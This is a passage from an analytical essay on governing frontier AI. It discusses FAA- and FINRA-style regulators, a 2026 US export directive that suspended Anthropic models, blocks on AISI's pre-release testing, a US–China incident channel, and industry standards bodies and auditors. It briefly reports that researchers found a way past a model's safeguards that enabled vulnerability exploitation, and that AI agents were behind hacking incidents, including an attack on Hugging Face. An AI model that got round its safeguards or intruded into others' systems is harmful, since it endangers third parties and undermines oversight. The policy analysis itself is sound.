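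A developer that dislikes the rules can keep a product out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with models that process both images and text, saying that European regulation was too unpredictable. The AI Act also applies mainly to models on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers a model that a company uses only internally. The AI Office has a much firmer legal basis than AISI, but AISI may see a model earlier if it has good relations with the developer.

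### A regulator like the aviation authority

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a US regulator for AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, and the FAA can ground a type that proves dangerous. A similar AI regulator could require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Such powers would need an act of Congress, so a new president could not remove them by revoking an executive order.

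The FAA's founding is an encouraging precedent for building an agency quickly. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Congress took up a bill to create the FAA in May 1958, the president signed it that August, and the new agency took over on the last day of the year, about seven months after Congress began work on the bill. It could start so soon because it inherited staff and control centres from an older agency. CAISI could give a new AI agency a similar but much smaller start.

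Certification would be harder to copy. The FAA can take five years or more to certify a completely new type of aircraft, while AI developers release new models every few months. Aviation engineers also know what to test because investigators have spent decades studying crashes. The UN panel found no comparable agreement on how to test AI, so an AI regulator might have to refuse models on contested evidence or approve them without knowing much about them.

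It would also depend heavily on the companies' own experts. The FAA let Boeing employees check much of the 737 MAX on its behalf, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. China and the EU didn't need American permission, because a government controls which aircraft may use its airspace. A government can ban a foreign AI model in the same way, but it would struggle to investigate the model without the developer's help.

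A large company also has a commercial reason to favour licensing, since it can afford lawyers and testers that a small competitor can't. That is a reason to examine the details of Amodei's proposal closely, but it doesn't show the idea is wrong. Boeing and Airbus probably benefit from the cost of aircraft certification too, but few passengers would want to abolish certification.

### How Washington took two models off the market

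In June 2026 the US government showed that it could act against a model without a new regulator. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5 for general users and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a smaller group. On 12 June the government sent the company a letter directing it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern behind it.

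The directive covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic chose to disable both models for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

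*Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used the Export Administration Regulations for the directive. Officials normally use these regulations to control goods, software and technical knowledge with military uses, and wilful violations can lead to prison. Letting a foreign citizen see controlled technology inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", which explains how the directive could apply to an engineer in San Francisco.

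National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It also explains why separating customers by nationality would have been difficult. Many companies reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests automatically. A request from an American sales platform may come from a German employee, or from an agent working for a customer in Brazil, and the model's developer can't easily tell who is behind it.

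Anthropic said the government's concern arose from a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. According to WTOP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model look for software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. Anthropic considered the problem narrow. Outsiders had little chance to judge who was right, because the government had not made its evidence public or shared it in any detail with the company.

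The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned for general use, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved. One department had kept a product from users in every country for 18 days without a treaty, a trial or a vote by any other government.

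The US government can make an American company stop serving a model to everyone, including customers abroad. No body in the earlier sections has comparable reach. The European AI Office, for example, can order a model off the European market only. If a Dutch hospital supplier had built its ordering system on Fable 5, neither the supplier nor the Dutch government would have had any say in what happened after the directive arrived.

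This reach depends on Anthropic running its models on computers it controls or rents, which lets it cut off a user in another country immediately. An export order can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and it doesn't directly bind a Chinese developer that serves its customers from China. It can also do harm at home, since American customers lost the models as well. If Washington does this often, foreign customers will have a good reason to choose models that it can't switch off.

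The June order on Anthropic probably also changed how companies interpret government requests. That month Trump had signed an executive order that set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. WTOP reports that participation was voluntary and that officials had not finished developing the framework. On 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI said it would temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the administration's request. OpenAI may have shared the government's concerns, but it had also just seen what the government could do to a competitor. Its cooperation is therefore poor evidence that it would have accepted an agency without that power behind it.

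### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, soon after the White House accord with technology companies. Its name comes from an executive order of 29 September that told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Trump's announcement that the force will report to him and his chief of staff.

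The group has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. It will also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and suggest better responses under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Because those responses would use existing authorities, the group could recommend more orders like June's without waiting for Congress.

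Trump founded the Force with an announcement, and he can change or abolish it the same way. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration has not presented the Force as a conventional regulator. It has no published power to test a model or fine a developer, though some of its members run agencies that can investigate companies. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and issued the June directive. The group has a broad task and direct access to the president, but it will start by producing a report.

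Its aims may also conflict, because Clayton must help the United States stay ahead in AI while advising on the risks of going too fast. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that a lead would help the country deal with dangers from its adversaries. A safety agency in a country without frontier developers doesn't face this conflict, but it has no domestic frontier models to test.

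### The network of institutes

Governments with testing agencies have tried to share the work. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would cooperate on research, safety evaluations and guidance, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. At a summit in Seoul that May, ten governments and the EU signed a statement on wider cooperation in AI safety science. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024.

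Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some had no safety institute when they joined. China was not a member, although its developers were among the American companies' closest rivals.

The members began with a joint test of Llama 3.1, a large model that Meta had published. They examined its general knowledge, its tendency to make up facts when summarising text, and its performance in several languages. They wanted to see whether institutes that followed the same plan would get the same results, which can depend on small choices such as how a tester words a question. In a second exercise, they compared the safeguards of two published models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. In a third, in 2025, they tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity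 risks.

If agencies used the same testing methods, Kenya, for example, could rely on Japan's results and focus its own testing on Kiswahili, which American developers may have neglected. The network also costs little to run because each agency pays its own staff.

But a joint method binds no one. The network can't require a developer to provide a model, and its members have not promised to act on each other's findings. If Singapore's testers judged a model unsafe, Canada could still allow its sale.

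In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name fits the members' joint work, which is mostly on the science of testing. The change may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the group, because its officials had little enthusiasm for AI safety.

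### Washington blocks AISI's early access

Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 showed how much Britain's position depended on Washington. Anthropic did not let AISI test the model before launch. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that the company had given no organisation outside the United States access to it.

On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. The White House had asked both companies not to share them with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model from an American company.

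It is unclear how complete the block was. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September, and British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The official's explanation suggests that Washington wanted to go first, not necessarily to exclude Britain permanently.

Going second could still leave AISI with very little time. Suppose a company finishes a model 40 days before launch and American officials take the full 30 days that the June framework allows. AISI then has ten days to test the model and persuade the company to fix any problems. It would have no time to do either before launch if the company moved the launch up to the day the Americans finish.

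Britain had no legal remedy. Its agreements with the developers were voluntary, and neither its 2024 partnership with the American institute nor the network required the United States to let Britain see a model. A British version of the EU's AI Act might not have helped, because such laws apply mainly to models that companies offer in the country's market, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States.

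The government lobbied instead, and on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test the latest models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives to talk. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he also confirmed that AISI was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list all the models it could access. The reversal came 41 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

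AISI's reputation probably helped, since the United States gains from the work of a well-funded ally with expert testers. But the decision stayed with the White House. When a reporter asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Kenya has less money and fewer testers, so it would presumably find it harder to get such a decision reversed.

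LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Narayan wants Britain to develop more of its own technology to gain influence. A British frontier developer would give AISI a model that Washington couldn't withhold, but building one would take years and enormous amounts of computing power. A quicker option would be for network members to ask developers for contracts with fixed access dates. A contract would not override an American export order, but it would make it harder for a company to quietly follow an informal request from the White House.

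### The line between Washington and Beijing

The lightest link between governments is an emergency channel, such as the one for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 along with their dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except that the American account uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese account uses "AI".

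China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that Chinese and US officials had held a first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Because it is part of the trade talks, it had senior officials and a meeting schedule from the start. It is also vulnerable to a trade dispute, since the countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

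Earlier contacts between the United States and China are a reason for caution. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI, but no regular series followed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. The balloon incident supports this argument, because a phone line doesn't help if one side refuses to answer.

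#### What a warning would require

If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, the company would have to notice, tell the US government and explain what its agents had done. American officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to Beijing. OpenAI took nine days to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. At that speed, Chinese officials could spend more than a week wondering whether the US government was behind the break-in.

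Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would also have to hire technical staff and agree on a threshold for warning each other. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

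Triolo's threshold would catch incidents early, but it might produce so many reports that officials stopped reading them carefully, and each report could reveal something about a company's security. Chan's would protect more secrets but might bring the warning too late to help. The governments could reduce these problems by agreeing on a short form for minor incidents and keeping direct calls for serious ones. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar. They set up a hotline for their leaders in 1963, and in 1988 they added centres that exchange routine notices about missiles in agreed formats.

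#### What had followed by December

On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries were still establishing the channel. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping the technology under human control. China's public summary did not mention those subjects. A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

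The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

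A promise on all military decisions would go well beyond Biden and Xi's November 2024 promise that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments put the 2024 promise in their official summaries. The new understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list that a machine has drawn up.

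The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, 63 days after the White House announced the channel, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. That pace seems normal when compared with the Board of Trade, another recent US–Chinese body. The presidents agreed on the Board at their May summit, and it first met by video on 13 November, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. The Board can start with farm exports, where both sides can see an immediate gain, whereas officials working on the AI channel have to decide how much to tell a rival about their own companies' failures.

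## Can industry-funded and multi-stakeholder bodies acquire real authority?

American officials can't warn China about a failure at an AI company until the company tells them about it. Companies could set up a body to collect reports of these failures without waiting for a law or another round of talks. They would only need to sign a contract or register a non-profit, and they could easily pay for the body.

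The same freedom makes these bodies weak. Companies that join a body voluntarily can also leave, and competitors that never joined don't have to follow its rules. Being strict is also legally risky for a private body, because a court may treat an agreement among competitors to delay their products as an illegal restraint of trade.

The Frontier Model Forum, the main industry group for AI safety, was set up quickly but has little power over its members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023. It had an executive director by October, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical papers on topics such as testing models for biological risks, and it helped start a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to warn each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These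 warnings can help a developer fix a flaw before attackers find it, but outsiders can't see how often members send them. The Forum has no published power to fine a member or hold back a model. Two of its founders, OpenAI and Anthropic, built the agents behind the incidents of summer 2026.

King Charles III's Dumfries House Principles took about three months, from a first meeting in September 2026 to publication on 4 December. They state that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic sent executives to the launch, but the principles were not designed to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

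Some private bodies have much more power than this. Three American examples, from the internet, nuclear energy and finance, show where they got it.

### ICANN and the internet's master list

A computer finds a website by consulting a hierarchy of directories. The top directory is the root zone, a small file that lists who runs .com, .org, .uk and every other ending. If an ending isn't in that file, most people can't reach the websites that use it.

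In the 1990s the computer scientist Jon Postel managed much of the internet's domain name system under a US government contract. In January 1998 he asked the operators of eight root servers to copy the root zone file from his computer instead of the official server, and they did. The White House objected, and Postel reversed the change within about a week. He had as much expert authority as anyone in the field, but the government controlled his contract.

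That June the Commerce Department published a plan to hand the work to a private non-profit. Postel and others founded the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) in September, and the department signed an agreement with it on 25 November. Engineers, companies and civil society groups develop ICANN's policies, while governments mostly advise.

ICANN enforces its policies across borders without a treaty, through a chain of contracts. It accredits the companies that sell domain names, and they must make their customers accept its rules. If a stranger registers a bank's name, for example, the bank can complain to a private panel. If the bank wins, the seller must transfer the name unless the stranger goes to court within ten business days.

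The US government let its last contract with ICANN expire in October 2016. ICANN kept its authority, partly because almost everyone benefits from having a single list of top-level domains, called the root zone. AI has no equivalent of this list. A developer can run and sell a model without appearing on anyone's list, so an AI body would need governments or large customers to insist on a listing.

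### INPO, the regulator and the insurer

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. They feared that another accident at any plant could ruin them all, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

INPO sends teams to each plant about every two years. The teams, which include engineers from other companies, watch people at work and rate the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others.

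Embarrassing executives in front of their peers did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a damning account of its management, and the top executives soon left. INPO had made similar criticisms before, but this time the plant was closed and losing money.

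Insurers also put pressure on plant owners. Federal rules require owners to carry insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer expects them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A company that left INPO could therefore lose the insurance it needs to operate legally.

Frontier developers might also see themselves as each other's hostages, since one company's accident can bring regulation on all of them. But they compete for the same customers, whereas most electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost no sales by helping each other. Federal law also doesn't require AI developers to insure against the harm their models might do. If Congress required such insurance, insurers would have a reason to pay for inspections, but few past claims to help them set premiums.

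### FINRA and the law behind it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it regulates. Congress created its legal basis in 1938 by letting brokers form associations supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The first association registered the following year, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

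Firms that deal in securities with the public must generally join FINRA. It can fine, suspend or expel a member, and expulsion usually ends the firm's brokerage business. Members can't cut off FINRA's funding by resigning, because they would then have to stop trading.

The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and must approve most of the important changes to them. A firm can appeal a punishment to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. This oversight supports Pinto's view that only states have a right to rule by coercion, since FINRA's right to write rules and punish firms comes from Congress.

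### Hassabis's proposal for AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. It would be American and overseen by the federal government. Most of its money would come from industry, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how it would work:

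1. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scored highly enough as a frontier model.
2. Developers would voluntarily share such models for up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception.
3. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter. It would eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.
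4. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

The rules could cover foreign models and models that anyone can download, but would exempt less capable ones. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough. Hassabis thought the body could be set up within months and ideally be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

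Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio understood the case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise roadmap to mandatory rules. Hassabis gives no deadline for the last step, mandatory testing, and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. A developer that opposed mandatory testing could argue for years that the science was not ready, and the UN panel's findings on measurement would support that argument. By contrast, Amodei's FAA-style agency could block releases from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

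Eastland and Cook reported in July, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, that the White House was already considering an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, partly because AI companies had complained about sudden interventions such as the June order against Anthropic. But a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

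Three companies then continued without the government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI had confirmed the project. According to a report by The Information, described in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The reports did not describe how it would enforce them.

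The change matters a great deal for Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to stockbrokers' fixed commissions, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. Companies that agreed to a slowdown through a purely private authority would not have that protection.

### The choices that would decide whether it works

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider a body like FINRA reasonable but think its design will decide whether people trust it. Those who examined the proposal for the think tank included former officials of the National Security Agency and the US standards institute.

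Their firmest advice is about funding. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They would therefore separate three jobs. Only funders outside the industry should pay for the work of deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested". AI companies could pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public should run the tests, possibly by pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with a civil rights group.

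They also want multi-year agreements that tie funding to access, including access to models that a company uses only internally. This would stop a developer from continuing to pay while quietly withdrawing access to its models.

FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public members' interests can change. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. They also suggest certifying a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, since a certificate for one version of a model soon becomes outdated.

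Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would approve the body's rules or punish a company that broke them. The precedents suggest that these choices matter at least as much as the board. Stockbrokers obey FINRA because the SEC backs its rules and because expulsion would put them out of business.

Approval would need a different timetable for AI. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested rule. At the faster of the growth rates used earlier, the length of tasks AI can complete would almost quadruple in that time. A supervisor could approve the procedure for writing tests and let the body change the tests without further approval.

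The US government would also need a new law to make membership compulsory, because the SEC's powers over FINRA cover brokers, not AI developers. Other federal agencies have explicit authority over such self-regulatory bodies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, supervises a private body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid, so Kahn's claim that the SEC is the only such agency is too narrow. The grid standards were voluntary for decades, until Congress passed a law to make them mandatory in 2005, two years after a blackout that affected about 50 million people. This history supports Bengio's request for a roadmap in advance.

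### What developers have promised, and who can hold them to it

While these plans were under discussion, developers began to give outside evaluators access. On 12 September Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026). On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was starting to get access like an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

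Evaluators embedded in an AI company could learn things that no buyer or foreign regulator can, such as how a model behaves before release. Anthropic says they should own no shares in the company. But Anthropic chose them and can end the arrangement, and no law requires it to follow their advice.

In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies made a weaker version of this promise: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give internal teams enough power to prevent hacking, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

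Each company can choose its own auditor. Londono (2026) suggests in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking its public promise. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it would have to show deception, which is hard when the promise is vague.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires, so a firm could help design a company's safety controls and then give those controls a good report. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the problem is real. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors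 and banned them from selling many other services to companies they audited.

California has more power over developers than the accord gives anyone. Since 1 January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside evaluators, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not require an audit, but the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. If Anthropic wrote a right of access for METR into its framework, California could enforce what is now a voluntary promise. The fine may not deter anyone, since the law defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of that.

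California has since legislated on independent verification and AI auditors, and Illinois has passed a law requiring audits. These laws give outside checks a basis that a company can't withdraw. In Congress, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed in October that independent auditors check covered models before release, but senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

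Australia's government went further on 10 November, when it announced plans to require frontier companies operating there to allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The day before, ten companies and six governments, but not Google or Meta, had made similar but voluntary promises in the Paris Call, by the count in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

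| Step | Who can compel a developer? | To do what? | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Nobody, beyond any contract | Give access | October 2026 |
| White House accord | Nobody directly; perhaps the Federal Trade Commission | Keep public promises | September 2026 |
| Paris Call | Nobody | Allow some independent tests | November 2026 |
| California's transparency act | The state's attorney general | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | January 2026 |
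| Australia's plan | A new regulator | Allow evaluations and report incidents | No date yet |

Private lawsuits may add some pressure. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, under a California law against computer intrusion. A large damages award would give every developer a financial reason to accept stricter checks, but a court case can take years.

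### Could philanthropy pay for an interim institution?

Charitable foundations are one source of the non-industry money that Nguyen and colleagues want. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, proposed that foundations pay for an international institution before governments agree on one. Its staff would bring together governments writing incompatible rules, develop good practice, and publish what they learned from testing different approaches. Governments could later use the results to build a permanent body.

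The main advantage is speed, since a foundation can approve a grant without a vote in parliament. It can also accept a risk of failure that a finance ministry might not. A body with no AI company among its funders would avoid FINRA's most obvious conflict of interest. Deb works for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on technology policy, so he has an interest here too.

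Foundations would have to spend much more than they have so far. Harris and Deb estimate that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That third comes to around $17 million a year for the whole field, while AISI has a budget of about £66 million.

Money can also give a philanthropic body leverage, but only over those who need it. In 1999 the Gates Foundation pledged $750 million to help start Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Governments that want the vaccines have to meet Gavi's conditions. A foundation could similarly pay to train regulators in countries with few AI experts, but it has nothing comparable to offer OpenAI or Google. An interim institution would have to rely on expert authority to influence frontier developers.

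METR is already a small example of this. It runs on donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free access and computing credits. Developers cooperate because METR has skilled staff and a good reputation, but it still had to wait for Anthropic to invite its team inside.

### Can public supervision prevent capture?

In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, James Görgen, a Brazilian government adviser, objects that American AI companies are designing their own regulators, and calls the plans of Amodei, Hassabis and Altman "institutions pre-designed by the regulated" (Görgen, 2026). This could lead to what economists call regulatory capture, in which companies choose tests that their own models pass or write rules that only a rich company can afford to follow.

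Bessent has the same worry, though he helped develop the White House plan. He told Congress in September that capture by the large labs "will stop innovation", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would protect most small companies, but not one about to catch up with the leaders.

Critics can find plenty of evidence in FINRA's record. Kahn cites a former head of enforcement who says some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply properly. FINRA also gained the power to warn investors about risky firms by labelling them "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, although a consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

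Defenders of self-regulation reply that a public supervisor can step in, as the SEC did with FINRA's predecessor in the 1990s. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. Avoiding them kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at customers' expense. Newspapers reported the finding in late May. Within a day, dealers in several large stocks began using odd eighths, and the gap fell by almost half.

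Two years later the SEC censured the dealers' association for failing to police its members and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement. Public supervision corrected the problem, but only after two outsiders had found it in price data the association did not control.

Supervisors can also be too lenient. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, but let it run about six weeks past the date they had first wanted it shut down. After it closed in early 2002, workers found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay. INPO's inspections had not prevented the damage either.

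ICANN's record shows why a second supervisor can help. In 2019 it removed the limit on the price of .org names, although almost all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. An investment firm then offered more than $1.1 billion for the organisation that runs .org. ICANN seemed likely to allow the sale, but California's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state, urged it to refuse, and two weeks later it did.

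Governments can also capture private bodies. In 2005 the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay approval of .xxx, a proposed top-level domain for pornographic sites, after conservative groups complained. ICANN later rejected the domain, and an independent panel found in 2010 that the rejection broke ICANN's own rules. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator that the White House controls, and the .xxx case supports his concern about political control.

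The reply to the capture objection is therefore only partly right. Public supervisors have corrected industry bodies, but often late, and usually after someone outside both the industry and the supervising agency found the evidence or applied pressure. The companies planning the Standards Authority have no supervisor for it. They could still let METR and other evaluators publish unfavourable results without the companies' approval, which would give outsiders something like the price data that Christie and Schultz used.

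## Does building fast cost legitimacy, and can a weak body be strengthened later?

The companies planning a Standards Authority can write its rules quickly because only three of them have to agree. Governments can likewise settle rules sooner by forming a club, a body that admits only selected members, but those rules will affect people whose governments had no say in them. A universal body gives every government a say but usually agrees on less.

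Guey and colleagues compared fifteen AI instruments and institutions. Four admit members on the basis of shared values, and all four emphasise rights and safety more than sovereignty and development. None of the four that are open to every state has that emphasis. The sample is small and the scoring slightly favours sovereignty and development, but the comparison suggests that governments looking for strict safety rules will mostly find them in groups that select their members by shared values.

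A club of countries can admit more members later. The Financial Action Task Force has grown from 16 members to 40, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) grew from 23 to 128. But latecomers have to accept rules that others wrote. China applied to rejoin the GATT in 1986 and negotiated for fifteen years before it entered the GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization.

### What gives an institution the right to rule?

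Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, set out a standard for judging whether an institution deserves support, rather than whether people believe it does. They reject three simpler standards. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments don't represent their own people. The continuing consent of democratic states is normally necessary but not sufficient, because democracies often ignore the interests of foreigners. A worldwide democracy would solve that problem, but there is no global political community to support one.

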